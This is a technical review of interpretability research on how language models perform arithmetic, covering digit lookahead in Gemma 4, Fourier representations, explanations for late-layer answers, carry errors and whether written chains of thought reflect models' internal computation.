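A model that writes one digit at a time could calculate each digit only when it is needed, or it could calculate the whole result first and store the later digits. Juan and colleagues found good evidence that Gemma 4 does the second for two-digit results. They tested addition and subtraction, each in text and in images, with results from 0 to 99. For each of these four kinds of problem, they applied distributed alignment search to the state after layer 43, at the position just before the answer. The search found 22-dimensional subspaces, and patching within them produced the intended answer in 69% to 86% of cases.

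The subspaces for text and images differed. A subspace learned from text and applied to images, or the reverse, recovered on average 53% of the effect for the same operation. After a rotation and a uniform rescaling, the figure rose to 91%. Gemma 4 thus arranges the results similarly for both formats, but along different directions. A probe trained on text could fail on images even when the same number is present.

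Juan and colleagues then divided each subspace into directions that the output layer can use to choose between digits and directions that it can't. To choose a digit, the output layer compares the state with ten unembedding vectors, one for each digit. Only the differences between these vectors affect which digit scores highest, and the differences span nine dimensions. They rotated the 22 directions so that nine of them contained all the overlap with these differences. If the model skipped its remaining layers, changing the state along the other 13 would not favour any digit over another.

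The 13 hidden directions nevertheless contain the number. To find out what the model uses them for, the researchers changed a problem such as 17+14=31 by taking the nine visible directions from one calculation and the 13 hidden ones from another. Suppose the visible part comes from a calculation with the result 52:

| Source of the hidden part | What Gemma 4 writes |
|---|---|
| The same calculation, 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
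| One with the same first digit, such as 57 | 57 in 69.2% of cases, 52 in 3.7% |
| An unrelated number | 57 in only 8.9% of cases |
| One with a different first digit, such as 67 | 57 in 51.6% of cases |

The figures are averages for such pairs across the four kinds of problem. In the last row, the 5 comes from the visible part and the 7 from the hidden part, although neither calculation has the result 57. When both parts came from the same calculation in that experiment, Gemma 4 gave that calculation's result in 74.5% of cases, which is the best possible rate. The hybrid answer appears much less often than that, but far too often to be an accident.

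Swapping the hidden part hardly affects the digit that the model writes immediately. For pairs such as 52 and 57, the probability of the shared first digit was 96.3% without the swap and 96.5% with it. The researchers then supplied this first digit and looked only at the next one. After the swap, the units digit of the hidden number ranked first in 77.6% of 1,536 trials. Its average probability was 74%, compared with 1% when both parts came from the other calculation.

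This is causal evidence that Gemma 4 stores the next digit before it writes the current one. The changed state is at an earlier position, so attention has to carry its effect to the position where the model predicts the second digit. At that position, Juan and colleagues found the effect in the directions that the output layer reads, mainly from layer 45 onwards. They did not identify the attention heads that carry it.

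The experiment doesn't show where the model does the addition, because by layer 43 the result had already been readable for about eight layers. The hidden directions also contain much the same arrangement of numbers when the model only has to repeat "43". They therefore seem to represent a number the model is about to write, however the model got it.

It also does not show how many digits a model can hold in reserve. For a two-digit result, the model has to hold only one further digit, which is compatible with the same short lookahead.

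Juan and colleagues repeated the main steps in Ministral-3-14B, a 40-layer model from Mistral. Their patches were much less effective at controlling its answers, with success rates between 30% and 40%. Swapping the hidden part still redirected the next digit in 39% of cases, about as often as the model gave the intended digit without a swap. The parts seem to have the same separate roles in this model, but the subspace captures less of what determines the answer.

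### Circles that matter more in Llama than in Gemma

Gemma 4's states also form a circle when sorted by the last digit of the result. Juan and colleagues found little order at layer 34, the beginnings of a circle at layer 35 and a clear one by layer 38. Probes alone might suggest that Gemma 4 represents sums in the same way as the layer-18 module in Llama-3.1-8B.

The researchers ranked the directions in each model's causal subspace by how closely they matched Fourier features, then patched only the top 11. In Llama-3.1-8B, these recovered about 84% of the effect of patching the whole subspace, but in Gemma 4 they recovered only about 23%. Gemma 4's other 11 directions recovered about 7% by themselves, so most of the effect appeared only when the researchers patched both groups together.

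The two percentages are not perfectly comparable because 11 directions made up more than two thirds of Llama's 16-dimensional subspace but only half of Gemma's. Even the best-matching directions overlapped with the Fourier features by an average of only 13% in Llama and 3% in Gemma, where 100% is a perfect match. The 84% therefore doesn't mean that Fourier features alone carry most of Llama's answer.

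Juan and colleagues found a similar contrast in a more direct test, in which they changed only the Fourier features to represent a different number. That number became Llama's top prediction in 52% of cases. In Gemma 4, it did so in about 5% of cases, close to chance, at all the layers and positions they tried. The circles can be read in both models, but causal evidence that they help determine the answer exists only for Llama.

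## Why the answer becomes readable late

In Llama 3, a probe can read the sum at about 59% of the model's depth, and in the other models that researchers have probed the answer appears later still. At least five explanations could account for the delay:

1. *Late transfer*: the operands reach the last position only in the middle layers.
2. *Successive carries*: the model works out carries and partial products in one layer after another.
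3. *Mismatched code*: the sum exists earlier, but in a form that the probe or the output layer doesn't fit.
4. *Deferral*: a model that writes one digit at a time can leave the remaining digits for later forward passes.
5. *Shared steps*: training on varied text favours general steps that many tasks can use over a short circuit for arithmetic alone.

Late transfer and successive carries would delay the computation of the sum, while a mismatched code would delay only its detection by a probe or the logit lens.

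### Late transfer

On this account, the last position can't represent the sum until attention has moved the operands there, and blocking that transfer should prevent a correct answer. Both predictions hold in Llama. Attention brings in the operands at around layers 15 to 17, and blocking the transfer in layer 15 sharply reduces performance.

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B an arithmetic question, replaced the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average state, and measured how much the answer's probabilities changed. All the tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and replacing their states in the second half had little effect. So the model depends on the operands at their own positions until about halfway.

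An ablation experiment in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) also points to the middle layers. Removing a subspace of the residual stream reduced addition accuracy most at layer 14 or 16, the middle of the five depths tested. Accuracy fell there by 53 percentage points in GPT-J, 47 in Pythia and 28 in Llama, compared with 16, 1.5 and 0 points at layer 8. The experiment doesn't show whether the middle layers hold operands still to be added or a sum already computed.

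Late transfer explains most of the delay before Llama forms the sum, since layer 18 adds the numbers almost as soon as both have arrived. It doesn't explain why the transfer happens only at layer 15. The earlier layers must do something useful, because the model gave no correct answers when simpler substitutes replaced them, but it isn't clear which part of their work takes so long. Late transfer also doesn't explain why the logit lens can't read the sum until at least four layers after it forms.

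### Carries in successive layers

If a model handled one column per layer, the carry out of the units column should appear first, then the carry out of the tens, then the hundreds. The small multiplication network that Satariyan and colleagues trained comes close to this, since it builds up its middle carries over several layers. Yan found no such order in Llama 3, where probe accuracy for the carries out of all three columns rose together from around layer 14. This is only weak evidence against a sequence, because a linear probe can itself compute a carry from the operands.

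The mistakes that models make are more informative. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann turn their conjecture of a one-column lookahead into an exact rule. Let $t_{i-1}$ be the total of the digits in the one column that the model considers and $k$ the number of operands. The model doesn't know what carry this column receives, so its guess for the carry into column $i$ is one of two values:

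$$\hat r_{i-1}\in\left\{\left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1}}{10}\right\rfloor,\ \left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1}+c_{\max}}{10}\right\rfloor\right\},\qquad c_{\max}=\left\lfloor\frac{9k}{10}\right\rfloor.$$

When the values differ, the model guesses at random. With two operands, this happens only if the column adds up to 9, as the tens do in 457+346.

Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were tested on five sets of 100 sums. The models usually got the hundreds digit right when the tens digits alone determined whether there was a carry, as in 252+163 or 236+125. They struggled when the tens digits added up to 9, both with a carry from the units (246+155) and without one (256+142).

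The researchers calculate that the heuristic should get 97.4% of first digits right. Gemma scored 97.1% without a solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one, while Mistral scored 94.6% and 97.5%. The match is less close than it looks because the calculation treats all 19 possible column totals as equally likely. With evenly distributed digits, a total of 9 occurs in 10% of problems, so guessing the carry at random in those cases would give 95% overall. Always assuming no carry would give 95.5%, the best possible result from one column. To reach 98%, Gemma must get about 80% of the problems with a total of 9 right, so it probably has some information about the units. This fits the finding that probes recovered the units digit slightly better than chance.

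Adding more operands makes larger carries possible, so the heuristic leaves more cases undecided. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as the heuristic predicts, and somewhat more than it predicts with eight to eleven operands.

Llama 3, which produces up to three digits per token, has the same difficulty between tokens. In 111,382+111,634=223,016, a carry from the tens passes through the hundreds into the thousands digit, which is part of the first answer token, 223. Llama's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply in such cases.

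These results count against the idea that answers appear late because the model has to work through long chains of carries. A model that passed carries along layer by layer would have enough layers for two columns, yet Gemma and Mistral often fail when a carry crosses two columns.

### Carry errors in larger models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for similar errors in commercial models, using sums of two random numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They wrote 100 problems for each length and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short program to calculate the sum.

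Two kinds of error were especially common. In a *misalignment*, the model adds one number as if it were shifted by some places, so 555555+123456 might become 5555550+123456. In a *close carry* error, the first wrong digit is off by 1 because the model carries when the next column, including any carry it receives, adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10.

| Developer | Model | Errors of these two kinds |
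|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |

Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mainly misaligned the operands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these results describe an earlier generation.

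Tokenization seems to contribute to misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, and the model was more accurate when the length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. A misaligned operand suggests that the model fetched the wrong digits rather than adding the right ones incorrectly.

The close carries match the account of Wen and colleagues, in which a model noisily estimates the carry potential and rounds it down. For two numbers, a column total of 9 or 10 means a potential between 0.9 and 1.1, close to the boundary where the carry changes. One-column lookahead explains only about half of these cases, the ones whose digits add up to 9 before any incoming carry, because it should have no trouble with digits that add up to 8 or 10.

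Bie and colleagues also tested whether one carry error makes another more likely. If a model makes an error at each close carry independently with probability $p$, it gets a problem with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. An error rate of 2% would leave 74% of answers correct when $n=15$. In problems with 15 close carries, the position of the first error often closely followed the pattern expected from independent errors, especially for Gemma 3, although several models did better on the last close carry.

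We would expect independent errors if a model estimates each carry separately, but a procedure that works through the columns in order could also produce them if it made occasional random errors. The experiment can't show how any of the models use their layers, because it measured only written answers and some of the models can reason in text before they answer.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

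The idea that depth is spent on executing steps makes a broader prediction, that a problem with more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this mostly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier tokens of a text and measured how much this changed the later layers' work on the tokens that followed. With $e_l$ for the effect of skipping layer $l$, they summarised the results as a depth score,

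$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l},$$

which is the average layer number weighted by importance. If later layers mattered more for hard problems, the score would rise with difficulty. It didn't, either across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, or with the number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions.

Layers in the second half also had little effect on one another's computations, although they mattered for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that these layers mainly refine the output probabilities.

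*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reached a similar conclusion for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The paper looked for the layer where the network switches from mostly erasing existing features to strengthening them. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, the switch came at layer 43 for everyday language and layer 46 for both school mathematics and high-school competition problems. The paper's other measures were less stable. One put the switch in a 1.5-billion-weight model at layer 20, 1 or 24, depending on the task.

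Both studies average over many answer tokens. A difficult problem can need a longer written solution without any single token being harder to compute, so these averages could miss a short sequence of carry steps. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using family stories that require combining 2 to 10 relationships and end in a one-word answer, such as "grandson". In most smaller models, the answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer however many relationships had to be combined. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a few other larger models, the answers to easier stories appeared several layers earlier.

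The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned models on the task, particularly when they did not try to preserve general language ability. Csordás and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on mathematics problems used more depth for later steps, whereas a fine-tuned Llama mostly did not. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), which removes layers and measures the loss in performance, finds that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning, but that this result depends heavily on the task, the model and the measure. Pretrained models can therefore use extra layers for extra steps, but there is little evidence that they routinely do.

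A comparison between models of different depths raises another difficulty for the idea that successive carries delay the answer. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth. If this holds for arithmetic, a result that forms at layer 18 of the smaller model would form at about layer 31 of the larger one, even though the sum requires no more steps. The number of layers before an answer appears would then be a poor measure of the number of arithmetic operations.

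### Whether longer carry chains delay the answer

A literature search found no study that measures whether a longer carry chain makes the answer readable at a later layer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes close. It trains probes for carries and answer digits after each of a model's 32 layers, and separately compares final accuracy on problems with no carry, an isolated carry or a carry that passes through every column. Grouping such probe results by chain length would help answer the question.

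Long carry chains make a task harder to learn. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to halve even numbers and turn odd numbers $n$ into $3n+1$. When the models had slightly too little training data, their accuracy on odd inputs in bases 8 and 16 fell with the length of the longest run of digits that can pass on an incoming carry. This result is about accuracy, so it doesn't show whether longer runs took more layers.

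Successive carries are therefore a weak explanation for most of the delay in pretrained models. A short sequence remains possible, particularly in multiplication, where patching suggests that Gemma 4 uses a column total.

### A sum in a form the tools don't fit

If the model encodes the answer in a form that the usual tool reads poorly, interventions should be able to control the answer, or a better-suited probe should be able to read it, before that tool finds it. This largely holds for the logit lens. In Qwen3-4B, probes identify the next digit six layers before the logit lens does, and in Llama the sum already controls the answer at layer 18.

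The delay in the logit lens may have little to do with arithmetic. In every model that Curth and colleagues tested, the lens assigned high probability to family words only from about two thirds of the way through the network. Middle layers may use a different format from the output layer, whatever the task.

There is less evidence that the sum exists many layers before a suitable probe can find it. In Gemma 4, Juan and colleagues found only a weak signal of the result before layer 35, where the probe succeeds and the circle of last digits first appears. If the model had arranged its results on that circle many layers earlier, the circle should have been visible then.

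*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a linear probe on an arithmetic-tuned Llama-3.2-1B could read the last digit of each operand at the answer position, but found hardly any trace of the sum's last digit. The model may not have formed the sum there, or it may have stored it in a way that this probe can't read.

The right form for a probe also differs between models. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* compares several shapes for each quantity and finds that the answer's units digit is best described by a torus (a doughnut-like surface) in GPT-J and Pythia, but by a shape the paper calls a ribbon in Llama. A probe designed for one model could therefore miss the answer in another model's earlier layers and detect it only in later ones.

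Searching for periodic patterns instead can make the answer seem readable earlier than it is. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Convergent Evolution* that number vectors can have a strong Fourier component of period 10 even when no linear probe can identify the last digit much better than guessing. This happens when the vectors for numbers with the same last digit are so scattered that they overlap with the vectors for numbers with other last digits. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 component in its number vectors than a transformer trained on the same text, but probes on the LSTM's vectors identified the last digit no better than chance.

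Gomezjurado Gonzalez found that a probe could recover a number's remainder modulo 8 from an untrained network as well as from a trained one, because in base 8 this remainder is the last input digit. When a probe seems to find an answer in an early layer, researchers need to compare that result with what the same probe recovers from the raw input and from an untrained model.

A mismatched code is a good explanation for the gap between probes and the logit lens, but it doesn't explain why Llama forms the sum only in layer 18.

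### Digits left for later

If models defer computing later digits until they need them, a model that writes one digit at a time should have little information about the later digits while it writes the first. The lookahead study found this for the units digit in Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. But Gemma 4 already holds the second digit of a two-digit result when it writes the first, so models don't defer everything they could.

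Gemma 4's stored second digit depends on a state after layer 43 of 48. This is surprising because Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of the layers in Llama 3.1 70B had hardly any effect on later tokens, except for some layers at the very top. Either the two models differ, or storing numbers is one function of those top layers.

Deferral mainly explains which digits are missing at the equals sign, not why the first digit appears late. A model that can leave other digits for later has less to compute in the first pass, so it could finish sooner. Llama 3, which has to produce a three-digit sum all at once, has the earliest readable answer among the models that researchers have probed. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ in other ways, but it is evidence against deferral as a cause of late answers.

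### Steps shared between tasks

If the shared-steps explanation is right, different tasks should use the same representations and weights, and the computation should be arranged differently in a model trained only on arithmetic. The layer-18 module fits the first prediction because it performs addition both in plain sums and in questions about months.

Different operations share fewer neurons. When Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 top-ranked neurons for addition and subtraction in each layer, the overlap averaged 19% for the units digit, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. They conclude that the two circuits are largely distinct. In a layer with 14,000 neurons, though, two random groups of 100 would overlap by less than 1% on average, so the circuits share more neurons than expected by chance.

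Text alone can also give a model a reusable number code. Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of ordinary text, then used linear probes to find the last digit of each number from 0 to 999 in the model's token vectors. They measured success with Cohen's κ, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect result, and repeated the training with altered text:

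| Numbers in the training text | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers per sequence | 77.2% |
| One number per sequence | 45.0% |
| Replaced by the numbers from another sequence | 28.8% |
| Each replaced by a random draw | About 0% |

A usable code depends on the words around a number and on the other numbers near it. The Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 remained after all of these changes, because they only require some numbers to be more frequent than others. This helps explain why such different models have the same periods.

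Training on arithmetic can also produce these periods. With three-digit tokens, a model adding nine-digit numbers must compute each output token modulo 1000, including any carry. This favours periods of 2, 5 and 10, which are factors of 1000. Fu and colleagues found these periods in all their networks trained on nine-digit sums. When they trained on sums that fit into one token and so never wrapped around, the representations varied with the random seed and the training method. In base 15, the periods changed to 3, 5 and 15.

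Fu and colleagues also found that a model trained on the unchanged text learned six- and nine-digit addition much faster than one trained on randomly drawn numbers. This is direct evidence that a code learned from general text is useful for arithmetic. It doesn't show that reuse makes the answer appear later, because the experiment didn't measure depth.

The order in which networks learn digits suggests that training doesn't naturally produce the schoolbook procedure either. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. The networks learned the highest digit first and the units last, even when the answers were written units first. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, they learned the digits at both ends first and the middle digits last.

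Zhao and colleagues attribute this to some patterns being easier to find than others. An operand's first digit helps predict the sum's first digit, but its last digit doesn't help predict the sum's last digit, because the other operands' random digits make every value equally likely. Once a network has learned something about a column's outgoing carry, the digits in that column help predict its answer digit. In a sum of two numbers, for instance, a column that produces no carry can't have an answer digit smaller than either of its operand digits.

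One test of this account replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The network then failed to learn the lower digits. It also failed when the thousands digit was correct but errors on it didn't count in training. These results give little reason to expect a trained network to compute carries from the units upwards, though the order in which a network learns digits need not match the order in which it computes them.

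Shared steps may explain why Llama prepares operands for a general module instead of adding them immediately. The evidence that this delays the answer is indirect, and narrow training doesn't always shorten a computation. The models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on mathematics used more depth for later steps.

### Which explanations fit together

The four explanations are compatible. In Llama, late transfer can limit how early the sum forms, and a mismatched code explains why the logit lens can't read the sum until some layers later. Shared steps could explain this arrangement. Deferral would apply only when an answer takes several tokens.

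Working through successive carries could take a few layers between the transfer and the finished sum. For the small numbers that Feucht and colleagues studied, Llama has very few layers for this, because the operands arrive just before layer 18. Three-digit sums with carries might take more layers.

To test this, researchers could compare 457+362=819 with 457+346=803. Both sums carry into the hundreds, but in the first the tens produce the carry alone, while in the second they need a carry from the units. Patching the last position layer by layer would show at which layer the hundreds digit can be changed, without relying on a probe that might compute the carry itself. If that layer were consistently later for sums like the second, the result would support the idea that the model computes carries one after another. If the layer were the same, the model would probably resolve both kinds of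 carry in parallel. Testing longer chains of carries would require longer numbers and a model that can add them reliably.

Other changes would test the remaining explanations:

| Change | Result that would support the explanation |
|---|---|
| Deliver both operands to the last position several layers early | Late transfer: the sum forms earlier |
| Change the state at a layer where only a probe succeeds | Mismatched code: the answer follows as if the sum were already complete |
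| Train the same model with one-digit and three-digit tokens | Deferral: the first digit's depth changes with the tokens |
| Train the same architecture on addition alone and on mixed text | Shared steps: the sum forms earlier with addition alone |

Testing an earlier transfer would be especially informative. In Mamidanna and colleagues' experiment, Llama failed when the transfer came just one layer late, which suggests that the layers able to add are fixed. If an earlier transfer did not make the answer readable sooner, the position of those layers would explain the delay, and the late transfer would only be a consequence of that position.

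## Arithmetic procedures carried out in written text

A language model can also write down intermediate results before it answers, as a person does on paper. This is simulated computation in its strongest sense, because the model carries out the procedure in the text as well as across its layers. Researchers call the written intermediate results a *chain of thought*.

### What a written step adds

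Each token the model writes adds a forward pass, so ten extra tokens give a 32-layer model another 320 layers of processing. Writing also lets a result from a late layer return to the early ones. If Llama forms a sum in layer 18 and the same layer must add another number to it, the model has to write the sum first. The written number then enters at the first layer, like any number in the prompt.

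Long multiplication splits 23×47 into two *partial products*, 7×23 and 40×23, and adds them. A model that spelled out every step might write the text in the left-hand column:

| Written text | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| 7×3=21 | Multiply two digits |
| 7×2=14, 14+2=16 | Multiply two digits, add the 2 carried from 21 |
| 7×23=161 | Copy 16 and 1 |
| 4×3=12 | Multiply two digits |
| 4×2=8, 8+1=9 | Multiply two digits, add the 1 carried from 12 |
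| 40×23=920 | Copy 9 and 2, append 0 |
| 1+0=1, 6+2=8, 1+9=10 | Add the columns of 161 and 920 |
| 161+920=1081 | Copy 10, 8 and 1 |

Every step is short, and no multiplication step gives more than 9×9+8=89, the largest digit product plus the largest carry. The weights need to supply only the multiplication table, small sums and copying, while attention finds the right digits in the text so far. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes 10,000 digit products, compared with four for two 2-digit numbers, but the model does the extra work by writing more tokens, so it needs no extra layers. However, finding the right digits becomes harder as the text grows.

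Models usually write less than this. If Llama goes straight to "161", it has to compute all of 7×23 in one pass, because "161" is a single token. The larger the written steps, the more of the procedure the layers have to carry out. Implicit chain-of-thought training taught a small network to multiply in its layers by gradually removing the written steps.

### A universal machine driven by a prompt

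In principle, a suitable prompt can make a model carry out any computation this way. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) demonstrated this in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a closed Google model, without changing its weights. They started from a known universal Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program given enough time and memory.

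They translated this machine into a *Lag system*, which keeps its whole memory in one string of symbols. At each step, the system reads the first two symbols, looks up the rule for that pair, adds one or two symbols to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. The translation needs 262 symbols and 2,027 rules. With a single prompt, and set to always output its highest-scoring token, Gemini applied all 2,027 rules correctly.

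Checking each rule once can be enough because a rule depends on only two symbols, so even a long program contains only pairs that have already been tested. The argument requires Gemini to always give the same output for the same pair. It also requires an unusual way of running the model, in which it reads from the front of a long string while its output is added to the far end.

The result doesn't measure how reliably Gemini runs long programs, which would take an enormous number of steps. To move one place to the right in a memory of $n$ symbols, the system needs

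$$n(n-1)^2+n+1$$

steps, or about 980,000 for 100 symbols. If just one output in a million were wrong at random, the system would complete a single such move without an error only 38% of the time.

Ordinary written arithmetic is much less controlled, since the text grows with every step and nobody can test every possible text. A model that can perform every step of a procedure can still fail to complete a long calculation. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the final version of the open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct finished all 128 of its written solutions to two-digit sums within 2,048 tokens, but only 33 of 128 for six-digit sums.

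### When the answer forms

A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write steps that fit it, so a written solution doesn't prove that the model used those steps. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine open models with 3 to 34 billion weights.

Kudo and colleagues gave the models chains of equations with single-digit values, such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?". The prompt included three solved examples to show how to write out the steps, which for this problem are "B=5", "A=1+5" and "A=6". They trained a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. The two sets had no equations in common.

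Before the models began to write, the best probes reached 18% to 26% accuracy for A and 29% to 67% for B, which takes a single addition. Once the models were writing, accuracy for both variables rose to 93% or more. A probe can easily read a digit that is already in the text, but accuracy rose a few tokens before each value appeared. The models therefore seem to work out each value shortly before they write it.

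Patching experiments on Qwen2.5-7B support this. Kudo and colleagues kept the written text fixed and replaced the hidden states at one equation, four layers at a time, with states from another problem. Patches in the question had little effect on the final answer, while patches in the written steps often changed it. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A=1+5", its output depended strongly on the states at "B=5" but not on those at "B=2+3". The model seems to have reused the written result instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

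Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the internal computation, but one of their comparisons limits that conclusion. When the examples showed only final answers, Qwen2.5-7B still got 77.8% of the problems right. The model can therefore often do both additions without writing the first result, but it delays the computation when the prompt calls for written steps.

The Olmo experiments show what happens when a model can already answer at the start. They compare three successive versions of the model:

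- *SFT*, after training on example responses.
- *DPO*, after further training on pairs of better and worse responses.
- *Full*, after a last stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

The researcher cut off written solutions to 77 sums of four- or six-digit numbers at successive points and had models answer immediately from each shortened solution. The models could often give the right answer before reading any steps, but their accuracy fell sharply after the first steps and recovered only near the end. For any pairing of the model that wrote the solution and the model that read it, at most 18.8% of answers were correct at the halfway point and stayed correct at every later point.

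The models may still have had the sum after they began writing. A half-finished solution may make the result of a single column a more likely continuation than the full answer. Still, having the right answer at the start doesn't show that a model will use it once it has begun to write.

### Changing the written steps

If a model gets its answer from the written steps, changing a step should change the answer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on products of two-digit numbers. The prompt required the model to write both partial products, add them and state the result.

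They then changed each of the two partial products by 1 to 9, in separate runs, and let the model continue. In 23×47, for example, changing 161 to 166 should change the total from 1081 to 1086. They counted the model as following its steps if at least one of the two new totals was exactly right.

| Model | Total follows an altered partial product | Unaltered partial products add up to the answer | Correct answers |
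|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.4% | 20.1% | 34.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% | 70.2% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.3% | 82.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.6% | 82.3% | 80.5% |

Hong and colleagues describe the figures in the first column inconsistently, sometimes as results of this test and sometimes as predictions from a probe trained on such results. For the two Qwen models, they state that the figures come from the test.

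Qwen3-8B failed to follow either change in about a third of the problems. Hong and colleagues attribute this to direct recall of the answer, but the model may instead have tried to add the altered numbers and made a mistake. Their main definition counts any total that doesn't match the altered numbers as recall, although their appendix reserves the term for totals that stay the same. Even an unchanged total may not come from memory, because 23×47 is still in the context and the model may compute the product directly. On the other hand, the test is lenient because it requires only one success in two runs.

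The test also makes the written steps disagree with a direct calculation, whereas in a correct solution both give the same answer. It can show which one the model follows when they disagree, but the model may normally use both.

Llama's results provide evidence without any alteration. It gave the correct answer to 34.7% of the problems, but its partial products added up to its answer in only 20.1%. In at least 14.6% of the problems, therefore, its answer was correct but did not equal the sum of the partial products it had written, so it can't have reached that answer by adding them correctly.

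As a second check, Hong and colleagues measured whether the model's attention concentrated on the partial products while it wrote the total. For Qwen3-8B, this measure agreed with the alteration test in 65.3% of cases. Classifying every case as "followed" would have agreed about as often, so the check adds little for that model. For Gemma, the measure agreed with the test in 78.4% of cases.

Qwen3-14B was more accurate than Qwen3-8B but followed its written steps less often. A larger model may be better at direct multiplication and so depend less on the text. This is only one comparison, and Hong and colleagues don't claim a general trend.

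Training can make a model depend more on what it writes. Hong and colleagues trained the three smaller models to give correct answers and to make their written steps agree with the computation a probe detected. Their best method raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 76.3% to 84.7%. Among the problems where agreement improved, changing a partial product altered the output in 29% of cases before training and 72% afterwards, averaged across the models. Selecting those problems exaggerates the effect, and the change across the whole test set was smaller.

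Wrong written steps could lead Olmo to a wrong answer on sums it was able to do directly. The researcher gave the model written solutions to 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers, cut off just before the final answer. In ten cases, the SFT version had written a solution that led to a wrong answer, although both SFT and Full answered correctly without any steps. After reading these solutions, SFT repeated the wrong answer all ten times and Full did so seven times. The test shows that the text influenced the answer, but not that the model recalculated it from the steps, because some of the solutions may already have contained the wrong total for the model to copy.

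Another experiment looked at carries in written solutions to four-digit sums. A solution might say that the tens give 12, "so carry 1", and then add this 1 in the hundreds column. The researcher stopped the model from attending to certain statements while it wrote the rest of the solution. Hiding only the statement that used the carry did little more damage than hiding a random one. Hiding both the statement that produced the carry and the one that used it had a larger effect:

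| Version | Nothing hidden | Two random statements hidden | Both carry statements hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 92.9% | 89.3% | 57.1% |
| DPO | 78.6% | 71.4% | 60.7% |
| Full | 92.9% | 78.6% | 53.6% |

The models therefore seem to use written carries and can often recover one from a nearby statement. But hiding the pair also changed other digits and sometimes kept the model from finishing, so the missing carry can't explain all the damage. The experiment may also have used only 28 problems instead of the reported 51, since all the percentages in the table are multiples of 1/28.

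Attempts to change the carry inside the model were much less successful. The researcher took pairs of sums that differed in one carry and swapped internal states just before the written solution reached the affected column. With distributed alignment search, the model gave the answer expected from the swapped carry in 1.6% of cases for SFT and 12.5% for Full. Copying the states of eight tokens at one layer never produced that answer. The models may spread the carry over more tokens or layers than these patches covered. They may also reread the carry from the text, which the patches left unchanged.

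### Direct answers and written solutions from the same weights

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* also compares direct answers with written solutions to the same sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers:

| Version | Sums compared | Correct directly | Correct with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 383 | 79.1% | 84.1% |
| DPO | 312 | 83.3% | 80.8% |
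| Full | 291 | 86.9% | 93.1% |

Only Full's improvement was statistically significant, and the data don't establish that it was larger than SFT's. The comparison excludes every sum for which either response was unfinished, including about half of Full's six-digit sums, so it provides little evidence about the cases where written steps might matter most.

Writing out the steps can lower accuracy on short sums. In the replay experiment, SFT and Full answered 99% and 98% of the sums correctly without any steps, but only 89% to 96% after reading a complete written solution. Each additional step is another chance to make a mistake, so answering directly is safer when the model can already do the sum.

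In a separate comparison on 77 longer sums, every version of the model got more answers right when given solutions written by Full than when given those written by SFT or DPO. The last stage of training seems to have improved the model's written solutions more than its ability to use them.

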